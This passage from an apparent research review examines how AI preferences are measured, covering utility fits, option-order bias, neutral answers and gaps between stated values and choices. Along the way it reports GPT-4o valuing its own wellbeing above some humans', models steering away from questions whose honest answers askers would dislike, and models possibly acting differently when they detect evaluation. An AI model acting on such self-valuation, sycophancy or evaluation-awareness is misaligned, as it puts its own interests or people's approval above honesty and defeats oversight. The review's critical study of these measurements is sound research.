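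In the three-option example, an even chance of A or C should have a utility of about 1.1, slightly above B's 0.85. The model should therefore choose the gamble over B about 57% of the time. If it nearly always chose B, the distances between utilities would still describe the noise in its choices well enough, but they would not correctly predict how it handles risk.

The mismatch was smaller in more capable models (a correlation of −0.874), though it didn't reach zero in any of them. To check whether these models had only learned to multiply prizes by probabilities, Mazeika and colleagues also tested uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. They compared each event's utility with those of the possible winners. The mismatch again shrank with capability, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.676. This is the study's best evidence that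 the distances reflect more than the noise in the choices.

Another experiment tested whether models value things as means to an end. In one of its 20 stories, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and working hard makes him more likely to get it. The more capable the model, the more closely its utilities for the two starting points matched its utilities for the endings they were likely to lead to. The match was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work lowered Bob's chances.

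The study's most striking results depend heavily on the distances. To compare, say, lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of various numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

When two quantities have equal utility, the model values them equally, and the ratio between them is an exchange rate. By this calculation, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and one atheist life as much as roughly ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some named people. That comparison used amounts of wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years, so it doesn't directly test how much the model values its survival, although Mazeika and colleagues describe the result as a model placing more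 worth on its own existence than on human wellbeing.

Because the curves are logarithmic, small errors in utility become large errors in the exchange rate. If $a$ were 0.5 for both countries, a rate of ten to one would correspond to a utility gap of only 1.15, and an error of 0.35 would double or halve the rate. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) estimated the utilities of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in settings such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of the outcomes held across settings, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn ten to one into anything from four to one to 25 to one. The rate would still be lopsided, but its exact value would depend on the setting.

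### Reading the scale from the logits

Buchanan and Foster read the logits of open-weight models, which takes one pass through the network per question instead of repeated sampling. At temperature 1, the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" is the Bradley–Terry gap for that question. Choosing "A" 99.9% of the time corresponds to a gap of 6.9, and choosing it 95% of the time corresponds to a gap of 2.9, but 20 samples can't distinguish these two rates.

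Logits also make it easier to separate a preference from a habit of choosing the first option. Buchanan and Foster present each pair in both orders, take the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B" each time, and halve the difference between the two results:

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

Suppose a model's preference for one portfolio is worth 1.39 logits and its bias toward the label "A" is worth 5. The logit for "A" then exceeds the logit for "B" by 6.39 when the preferred portfolio is labelled "A", and by 3.61 when it is labelled "B". Half the difference between these gaps is 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for that portfolio. Sampled answers from the same model would nearly all be "A", so averaging over the two orders would give the preferred portfolio a rate of about 51%, and Mazeika and colleagues would record near-indifference.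 The logit correction assumes that the label bias is the same in both orders.

Buchanan and Foster described each portfolio by its expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in per cent. Instead of fitting a separate utility to every portfolio, they assumed a formula:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

The number $\beta$ measures risk aversion, and $\kappa$ converts utility into logits. Suppose a model chooses between a safer portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10% and a riskier one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 25%. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, with a $\beta$ of about 0.0045 and a $\kappa$ of 1.48, the fitted formula gives an 87% probability of choosing the riskier portfolio. For Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, with a $\beta$ of 0.0114 and a $\kappa$ of 0.098, the probability is 43%.

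Ministral's choice is closer to even than Gemma's, but its utility gap is larger. For Ministral, the safer portfolio is better by 2.9 percentage points of return, while for Gemma the riskier one is better by 1.3. Ministral's choice is closer to even because its choices are much noisier. If the formula is right, we can separate the strength of a preference from noise here because return gives both models a common unit, which outcomes like kayaks and asteroids lack.

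To check how consistent the choices were, Buchanan and Foster scored their twelve models on six indices, each running from 0 to 1.

| Index | What a high score means | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It gives both labels the same probability when the portfolios are identical | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 |
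| Transitivity | Its choices among three portfolios don't form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the preference passes through indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others leaves the odds between those two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

The models did well on the indices that concern the order of the portfolios, but badly on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns strength of preference. A score of 0.5 on that index means that an option no sensible investor would pick changed the odds by a factor of three. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not.

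Low reflexivity does no direct harm, since it doesn't matter which of two identical portfolios a model picks. But among the open-weight models, the order in which the two portfolios appeared decided 42% of choices between portfolios of nearly equal utility, and none of the choices in which one portfolio was clearly better. Order therefore most distorts the close choices, which provide most of the information about how far apart two utilities are.

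### What a good fit leaves open

A Bradley–Terry model of 500 options must match all the choice rates with only 499 free parameters, a restriction that Fang and colleagues stress. A good fit therefore shows that the choices are orderly.

A high score is possible even when a model's answers don't fully follow a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). In one set, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, the inconsistencies were too large to be explained by one ranking with the same amount of noise on every option. Mazeika and colleagues' version allows different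 amounts of noise for different outcomes, so it could explain some of these inconsistencies, but not a cycle like this one.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it follows A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. It will then pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though none of its rankings is cyclic. Mixtures of this kind often predicted held-out choices better than a single scale, especially in the car dilemmas, but one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices about whom the car should hit. Chawla and colleagues say that models behave *as if* they had such rankings, but make no claim about the mechanism.

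Two of the four sets had nothing to do with values. The models had to say which of two US cities has more people, or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. For three of the seven models, a single scale could describe the answers about cities. The natural interpretation is that this scale reflects each model's population estimates, not a preference for large cities.

GPT-4o's orderly choices among the 500 outcomes could likewise come from its own evaluation of each outcome, from an estimate of what most people would prefer, or from a view of what a helpful assistant should say. Any of the three could produce 92.0% accuracy and few cycles. Mazeika and colleagues had to examine the activations to find out what happens inside the network between reading the question and answering with a letter.

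## Do the results depend on how the question is asked?

GPT-4o's 500 scores come from one kind of question, in which the model sees two options and must answer "A" or "B". If the scores describe the model and not just its response to that kind of question, they should change little when the experimenter swaps the options, rewords the question or lets the model decline to choose. In the experiments so far, the broad order of the options usually stays the same after such changes, but the results of close comparisons and the distances between options often change.

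### Option order

Many models favour an option for reasons unrelated to its content. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked 59 language model versions to pick from lists of labels and told them the labels meant nothing. When the labels were ZK, MP, RV and QT, in changing orders, a Cohere model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers. Grok 3 picked the first label all 50 times. In the two-task experiment, "A" always comes first, so a habit of saying "A" looks the same as a habit of picking the first option. Swapping the tasks balances out both habits.

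Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options doesn't fully recover its underlying preference. Suppose that, without order bias, a model would choose the vaccine task over the washing machine task with odds of four to one, and that it picks the first of two equally attractive tasks with odds of nine to one. If the two influences multiply, the odds of picking the vaccine task are 36 to one when it comes first and four to nine when it comes second. The model then picks the vaccine task 97% of the time in one order and 31% in the other, an average of 64%. An experimenter who fits utilities to that average would infer odds of 1.8 to one instead of four to one.

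Fitting a position term solves this problem much as Buchanan and Foster's logit correction does, but it uses sampled answers. The log odds of picking the vaccine task are the utility gap plus the bias when it comes first ($\ln 36 \approx 3.58$), and the gap minus the bias when it comes second ($\ln\tfrac{4}{9} \approx -0.81$). The gap is therefore half the sum of these two values, 1.39, and the bias is half their difference, 2.20.

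In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the gaps shrink without this term. They studied models that judge which of two chatbot replies is better, but the same mathematics applies here. Averaging over both orders multiplies small gaps by about $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the rate of picking the first of two equally good options minus the rate of picking the second. With rates of 90% and 10%, $D$ is 0.8, and small gaps shrink to 36% of their true size. Large gaps shrink less (a gap of 5 would keep about 70% of its size), so averaging also distorts the relative distances between options. The shrinkage they observed in 15 AI judges closely matched the formula's predictions.

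A position term can't recover a preference that doesn't affect the answers. One judge, a DeepSeek model, picked the first reply more than 99% of the time, and its estimated sensitivity to quality was zero even with the correction. An experimenter who compared only these two tasks, always with vaccines first, would also be unable to separate the gap from the bias, because the answers would reflect only their sum. *DIAL* (2026), another study of AI judges, states more generally that the bias can be separated as long as no set of scores could produce the same pattern.

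Mazeika and colleagues defend treating a model that answers "A" in both orders as indifferent, because averaging over the orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models. But a constant bias towards the first option would have the same effect. If that bias is nine to one, the model will usually choose an option it prefers by 1,000 to one in either order, but will usually reject an option it only weakly prefers when that option comes second. The bias would then change only close choices, and averaging would improve the fit. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the logits across the two orders for the "always A" pairs. A small difference that agreed with the model's other choices would indicate a hidden preference, while no difference would indicate indifference.

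### Changes of format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models' answers to surveys of cultural values change with details of format that shouldn't matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion polls. Each question had four possible answers, ranging, for example, from "very important" to "not at all important". They reversed the order of the answers, or had the models reply in words instead of with a number. Either change often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

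So a trivial change of format can matter more than the typical difference between countries. But 0.114 is modest in absolute terms. Neighbouring answers are a third of the scale apart, so moving one answer in three by a single step would produce a difference nearly that large.

Khan and colleagues also had the models assess 600 pairs of cover letters, each pair rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied four things:

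- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each separately
- whether it gave its reasons before the rating
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the model acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Each change had a significant effect on some values but not on others. The largest single effect came from asking for reasons, which changed the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks. Changing the role is less clearly trivial than the other changes, since a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter.

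Researchers disagree about how much the format matters. According to a review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for order and labels and found that models' survey answers were close to random, while Moore and colleagues found that models' answers were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

### Neutral answers

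The most direct challenge to the rankings of human lives comes from Khan and colleagues, who had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" every time when a five-point scale offered it as the middle option. Khan and colleagues conclude that the way a question is asked largely creates such answers, and that it is risky to read the ranking as a bias within the model. They averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure directly.

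Both results could come from a model with a weak but real preference. In 1970 Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses his version to analyse choices between chatbot replies that contain adverts. If each option has a strength $v = e^{u}$, then

$$P(\text{neutral}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{v_x v_y}}{v_x + v_y + \nu\sqrt{v_x v_y}}$$

where $\nu$ is the chooser's general readiness to give a neutral answer. Let the vaccine task have strength 4 and the washing machine strength 1. If $\nu$ is 10, the model is neutral 80% of the time, picks vaccines 16% of the time and picks the washing machine 4% of the time. The odds between the two tasks are still four to one. If $\nu$ is 1,000, the model is neutral 99.75% of the time. The country experiment collected 330 answers on each scale, and this model would have a 44% chance of giving 330 neutral answers in a row.

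A model that repeatedly gives neutral answers may therefore still lean one way. That lean may matter when the model has no neutral option, for example when it has to divide a fixed budget between two countries.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how allowing neutral answers affects the results for 24 models. For each model, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. One ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and the other came from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model chose between two actions that served different values. In some versions, the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and the researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings. They measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship.

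| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions helps because it removes close comparisons, where something as minor as option order can decide the answer. Suppose truthfulness wins four of its five clear comparisons with other values, creativity wins one of its five, and each wins half of its ten close ones. Under forced choice, their win rates are 60% and 40%. Without the close comparisons, the rates are 80% and 20%, so a few arbitrary answers are less likely to reverse the two values' ranking.

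In the dilemmas, many models gave so many neutral answers that few were left for ranking their values. A model that is neutral 98% of the time leaves 60 dilemmas for ordering 16 values, and those may be unusual cases. The correlation therefore collapsed largely because of missing data, and the collapse doesn't show that the models had no priorities. A model that answers "depends" isn't necessarily indifferent either, since it may have a firm preference once it knows more details.

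The middle row of the table is some evidence for weak but real preferences. Many models would have given neutral answers to the dilemmas if allowed, yet their forced choices tended to agree with the priorities they stated when free to abstain. Arbitrary choices would not have shown this agreement. Llama-3.1-405B is a poor example of this, however, because the Llama models mostly kept choosing even when they could abstain.

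### Changes of wording and setting

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities. They asked for each choice in 50 ways that mean nearly the same thing, and tested whether 29 features of the options affected the results. Some tendencies appeared in every model, such as choosing the larger number, which the models did in 70–79% of comparisons. Others were specific to one model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 picking the first of two names 82% of the time, while the other four did so 51–57% of the time.

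Rewording the question could strengthen, weaken or reverse a bias. When asked which name it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly picked the one earlier in the alphabet. That is a sensible reading of the question, but most of the effects of rewording had no obvious explanation. Wording typically accounted for 1–20% of the variation in outcomes, and most of the rest was chance.

Wording also affected how coherent the choices looked. Blumer and colleagues found the single ranking that best fitted each set of choices, then counted the choices that contradicted it. Only 0.2% contradicted it when the model was asked which of two numbers it would "put first", compared with a third when it was asked which number it "personally fancied". In the first case, the model was probably just sorting numbers, not expressing a preference.

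In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among twelve options, either in free text or in a format that forced a choice. The options ranged from designing a cheap water filter to planning the sabotage of nuclear plants, and one was to do nothing. Doing nothing was scored as zero, so a negative score meant that a model would tend to do nothing rather than the task. Each task's score had the same sign in both models and both formats, but its size sometimes differed substantially. This was partly because both models often refused in free text to choose between two harmful tasks, which left little evidence about how much worse one was than the other.

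Mazeika and colleagues ran robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They asked their questions in seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long software engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across the versions, which is good evidence that the results don't depend on one particular wording. But every version was a forced choice, so the checks don't address the effect of allowing a neutral answer. And because the outcomes range widely, from a kayak to an asteroid strike, the correlation can stay high even if outcomes with similar utilities change order.

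Trhlik and colleagues varied the writing task and found that the rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of them when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no writing task.

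The setting of a question affected the results much more than its wording. In a related test of one Llama model's preferences between countries, rewording made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, while changing the setting did so in 37%. The bare question that most studies use was not a neutral baseline, since it produced more divergent rankings of the outcomes than any other setting except the Reddit post.

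### Weak preferences or constructed ones?

Survey researchers have long found that people give inconsistent answers too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reviews this research because developers train models on people's ratings. In 1964 Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later surveys found that adding an "I don't know" option changed the results substantially. People may also choose A over B and then give B the higher rating. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference on the spot, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than recall one they already have.

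Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some inconsistent answers may reflect real preferences. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may weakly prefer A. But someone with no preference, or with a habit such as favouring the first option, could produce the same 75%, and a random utility model doesn't distinguish these cases. Genuine preferences tend to be stable over time and across rewordings, fit with related attitudes and predict behaviour.

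Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences fit together in this way. They kept the forced choice and both orders but wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it. The test is strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, but reasoning improved the results substantially, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25% to 58%. Reasoning might help a model retrieve its stored utilities with less noise or construct a more orderly answer.

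If a model uses the same stored utilities every time, changing the question should affect the noise, the position bias and how often the model answers neutrally, but not the underlying ranking. Neutral answers should also be most common for pairs where its forced choices split nearly evenly. An experimenter could test this by finding two everyday objects with the same forced-choice gap as lives in two countries. If GPT-4o gives neutral answers about the lives but not about the objects, its neutrality depends on the topic and not just on how close the utilities are. Training it to treat all lives as equal could have that effect.

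If models construct their answers, their rankings should change with the considerations the question raises, and related models may well change in the same direction. Trhlik and colleagues found this pattern in all five models they tested, which ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script and countries of the Global North higher when answering the bare question. Random noise would not move five models the same way. Separate stored utilities for each setting or persona could also explain the pattern, but the more sets of utilities this explanation allows, the less it predicts about an untried setting.

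Any model that has learned what people generally want would rank a kayak above an asteroid strike in every format, so a stable broad order doesn't show that the model has a single stored scale. Comparisons between options of similar value are a better test, and the evidence from them fits preferences constructed when the question is asked, or utilities that vary with the setting, better than it fits a single stored scale.

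The dispositional account is compatible with all of these results. GPT-4o tends to rank countries when it must choose and to decline when it is allowed to. On this account, neither tendency is more truly its preference than the other. The claim "GPT-4o values Japanese lives above American ones" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the model could decline, just as "this substance dissolves" is incomplete without naming the liquid.

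## Does a model choose as it says it would?

If a model's answers depend on how the question is asked, its general statements may well differ from its particular choices. Studies that compare the two usually find a gap. The meaning of that gap depends on what the researchers count as a choice. In some studies the model chooses within an imagined scenario. In others it makes a decision it might face in practical use, such as a diagnosis, or has to carry out the task it picks.

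### Choices in imagined scenarios

For *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han wrote 23 general questions about principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each question in ten paraphrases, then gave the model several concrete scenarios and counted how often its choices followed the same principle. Their simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the two rates:

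$$D = |P(\text{principle} \mid \text{scenario}) - P(\text{principle})|$$

It averaged 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in 90% of its general answers but followed it in 53% of the scenarios would score 0.37. The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, although it did choose in the scenarios.

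Part of the deviation is due to chance, because $D$ can't be negative and so random differences don't cancel out. If a model follows a principle half the time in both settings, its rates over ten answers in each will still differ by about 0.18 on average. Gu, Wang and Han also calculate KL divergence, which was much higher for GPT-4.1 than for Gemini, and they infer that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. But KL divergence is calculated from the same answer rates, so it can't show what happens inside either model. It also gives more weight to changes that start near 0 or 100%. For example, it is 0.23 for a fall from 95% to 75% but 0.08 for a fall from 60% to 40%.

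A bigger problem is that many scenarios don't test the principle the model agreed with. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. It would not have the car swerve into two people, and the researchers count this as a deviation, although the general question was about one life. GPT-4.1 also agreed that pay should depend on contribution. In the matching scenario, someone contributes 5% less than others but insists on equal bonuses, and the model is asked for the motive. GPT-4.1 said that a colleague would be trying to maximise his pay, but that "you" would be pointing out how hard performance is to measure. These answers show a double standard about motives, but they don't show how GPT-4.1 thinks pay should be set.

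Some of the general questions are about people, not the model. GPT-4.1 said that people value looks over money when choosing a partner. It then chose the better-looking partner when the prompt began "You are Peter" and the richer one when it began "You are Kate". Nottingham objects to giving the model a human character, and the answers may well be guesses about what Peter and Kate would do. But the example still shows a fault in how the model explains itself. When the researchers asked it to justify Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and financial stability and didn't mention gender, although Peter had the same looks and income.

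Wang and colleagues object that a choice in a hypothetical scenario is just another statement, and this objection applies to all of these cases. It is weaker for a language model than for a person, because a real case also reaches the model as text. A model working as an agent may get a prompt much like the one in the experiment, and if it responds to both in the same way, the hypothetical choice predicts the real one. This needs to be tested, since many models can tell when they are being evaluated and may respond differently.

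Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested more values in more settings. They asked seven models how far they agreed with each of 56 values in settings that paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria. In a separate prompt, each model chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. One model disagreed with the value "social power" at work in India, but chose to make decisions for a team and hold everyone to its deadlines.

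Agreement between the two answers looks poor on the study's main measure, the F1 score, which ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is perfect. But the two answers conflicted in only 14–19% of the 7,392 pairs. The F1 score is much lower than this suggests because it ignores every pair in which the model accepted the value both times, and models accepted most values. Suppose that in 100 pairs a model accepts the value both times in 75, rejects it both times in 10 and gives conflicting answers in 15. Then

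$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 10}{2 \times 10 + 15} \approx 0.57$$

If the model's actions were unrelated to its statements, about 29 of the 100 pairs would conflict. Only 15 did, so its actions match its statements more often than they would by chance, but far from always.

The test materials may explain some of the conflicts. A language model wrote the actions, and Shen and colleagues asked annotators from the relevant cultures to check 90 of them. The annotators accepted 88% as correct. If one action in eight doesn't properly express its value, these errors could produce a good share of the mismatches. Even a correct action is only one of many ways to express a value, so someone can reject social power as a guiding value and still think a team needs deadlines.

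People show a similar gap. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, then had both groups choose among actions in dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices reflected was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values, these figures are too imprecise to show that models are less consistent than people.

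The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or above, so the choices of another company's model predicted a model's choices far better than its own questionnaire answers did. Average human choices also correlated with the models' choices at 0.99. This is probably because some options were better advice than others, whichever value they were meant to express. A person who rates tradition low can still think that the traditional option is the sensible one for a particular family.

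### Diagnosing patients

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied how models weigh the errors they could make in a diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic. For each patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. The researchers needed this estimate to tell whether a model ruled out a disease because it gave the disease a low probability or because it put little weight on missing it.

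Let $p$ be the model's probability that the patient has the condition. If a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed condition $c_{FN}$ and a deferral $c_D$, the expected costs of the three options are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed condition and 0.5 for a deferral. A model that minimises expected loss will rule out the condition when its probability $p$ that the condition is present is below 12.5%, diagnose it when $p$ is above 50%, and defer in between. We can also infer the losses from a model's decisions. If a model defers whenever $p$ is between 5% and 80%, and the loss for a false alarm is again 1, its decisions imply a loss of only 0.2 for a deferral and still 4 for a missed condition.

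Real decisions don't follow such clean thresholds, so Yamin and colleagues assumed softmax noise and found the costs that made each model's decisions most likely. Only the ratios between these costs are meaningful, just as only the gaps between scores are meaningful in a Bradley–Terry fit. They then counted how often the model picked the option with the lowest expected cost, first using the fitted costs and then using the costs the model had stated. For the last column of the table, they showed the model its own probability estimate in the prompt before it decided, and fitted the costs again.

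| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three options at random, which would match a third of them. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse it is to miss a condition than to raise a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied.

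Llama is an exception. The costs it stated for each patient matched its decisions almost as often as the fitted costs did overall, and more often in three of the four medical problems. Stated costs can match more often because the fitting procedure maximises the likelihood of the decisions, not the number of exact matches. But both sets of costs matched only about 60% of Llama's decisions, so neither describes them well, and Llama may have had no consistent costs to report.

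The size of GPT-5's gap also depends on how the researchers asked about deferral. In the decision prompt, a model defers by answering "No" when asked whether it can make a decision about the patient. That answer may express a lack of confidence, or the caution that developers train into models for medical questions. When the researchers asked about costs, they described deferral as sending the patient for further tests. A model could think, without contradicting itself, that tests are expensive and that it can't make a diagnosis.

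With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs matched none of its diabetes decisions, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%. A model that almost always defers would produce this pattern, because a tiny deferral cost predicts every deferral and a larger one may predict none. Without diabetes, the averages are still far apart, at 32% for the stated costs and 77% for the fitted ones.

Yamin and colleagues appear to have tested the fitted costs on the same decisions they used to fit them. That gives the fitted costs an advantage, but fitting only three costs for each model and condition can't explain a difference of 45 points. A more serious concern is that the researchers asked what the relative costs "should be" in a system for diagnosing patients, not what costs the model was using. A doctor who thinks missed diagnoses should count for more than they do in her own practice would also fail this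 test, even if she knew how she makes her decisions.

The last column of the table suggests another reason why the stated costs fail. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the models deferred less and their decisions fitted a set of costs much better. The estimate added no new information, since the model had already worked it out in the other conversation. So the costs implied by a model's decisions depend on whether the prompt states the uncertainty as a number, and no single report of its costs could be right for both prompts.

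The researchers also wrote the costs into the prompt and asked the model to decide accordingly. The implied costs usually moved towards the ones in the prompt, but often stopped short or overshot. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than either. A model that can't reliably apply costs it has just read might also fail to apply costs it sincerely endorses. So when a model's choices don't match its stated costs, it may know its policy but fail to carry it out.

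Fitted costs helped predict how much a prompt would improve the model's decisions. Predictions that assumed the model would adopt the given costs exactly had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs fitted to the model's decisions after it read the prompt. Part of that rise is automatic, because the same decisions also determine the improvement.

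### Tasks the model has to perform

No patient depended on these diagnoses, but the 20 models that Wang and colleagues studied had to carry out the tasks they chose. The three experiments covered tedious and creative work, questions from the website Quora, and realistic occupational tasks from OpenAI's GDPval collection.

The models showed an aversion to tedious work when they chose between two lists of the same kind of work, one twice as long as the other. The tedious jobs were sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Most pairs of lists ranged from five items against ten to 80 against 160. Models might choose the shorter list just to avoid long outputs, so the researchers adjusted for output length and measured the aversion by how much more often models chose the shorter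 list for tedious work than for creative work. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reason before answering and a less certain 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason.

Wang and colleagues had each model write 20 pieces on any subject, to find out what models choose when no one asks them for anything. A language model labelled 84% of the 400 pieces "contemplative". The same language model also wrote questions that could have prompted some of the pieces, such as why fungi are special. The researchers call these "leisure" questions and mixed them with questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all other kinds, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means the model is ten times as likely to choose that question as the other.

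The result shows that what models write freely predicts which questions they pick, so the two behaviours are consistent in this respect. It is less clear that the result shows a taste for leisure. The fungi question is also a request to explain a concept, and models ranked such requests second. In addition, a language model wrote the leisure questions. It was told to imitate the messiness of real ones, but it may still have left traces that other models favour.

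Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. With other features held equal, such a question rated about 310 Elo points lower, or odds of about six to one against choosing it. Each model labelled the questions for itself, but the pattern was similar when the researchers used the majority's labels. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because a model that avoids awkward questions doesn't have to flatter anyone. But the experiment doesn't show that the avoidance is covert, because nobody asked the models whether they would rather avoid such questions, and they might have said yes.

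In the occupational experiment, professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The researchers stopped the models after 300 tokens to save money, but the prompt didn't mention this limit and read as though the models would have to do the whole job.

Wang and colleagues treat the task as the model's stake, in place of the money that economists use. One reason to doubt that the task works as a stake is that a model without reasoning picks "A" or "B" before it has produced any of the work, so the work can affect the choice only through the words in the prompt that announce it. The tedium result doesn't remove this doubt, because people in human writing often avoid boring work. A model that had learned this pattern might choose the shorter list even if it didn't have to do anything afterwards.

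A simple test would be to repeat the two-task experiment from the beginning, telling the model to carry out its choice in 100 conversations and asking only for the letter in another 100. If the model picked the vaccine task 80% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, having to do the work would affect its choice in some way. If the rate were 80% in both, the quicker method of asking only for the letter would be just as informative. Wang and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their results can't show whether models choose as they say they would.

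Tagliabue and Dung (2025) come closer to testing this in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, because they recorded both what models said and what they did. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, using three wordings 100 times each. Consciousness was among the most common themes for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters, where it had to reply to every letter it opened. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, the favoured room cost the most to enter, or the room of criticism paid the most coins.

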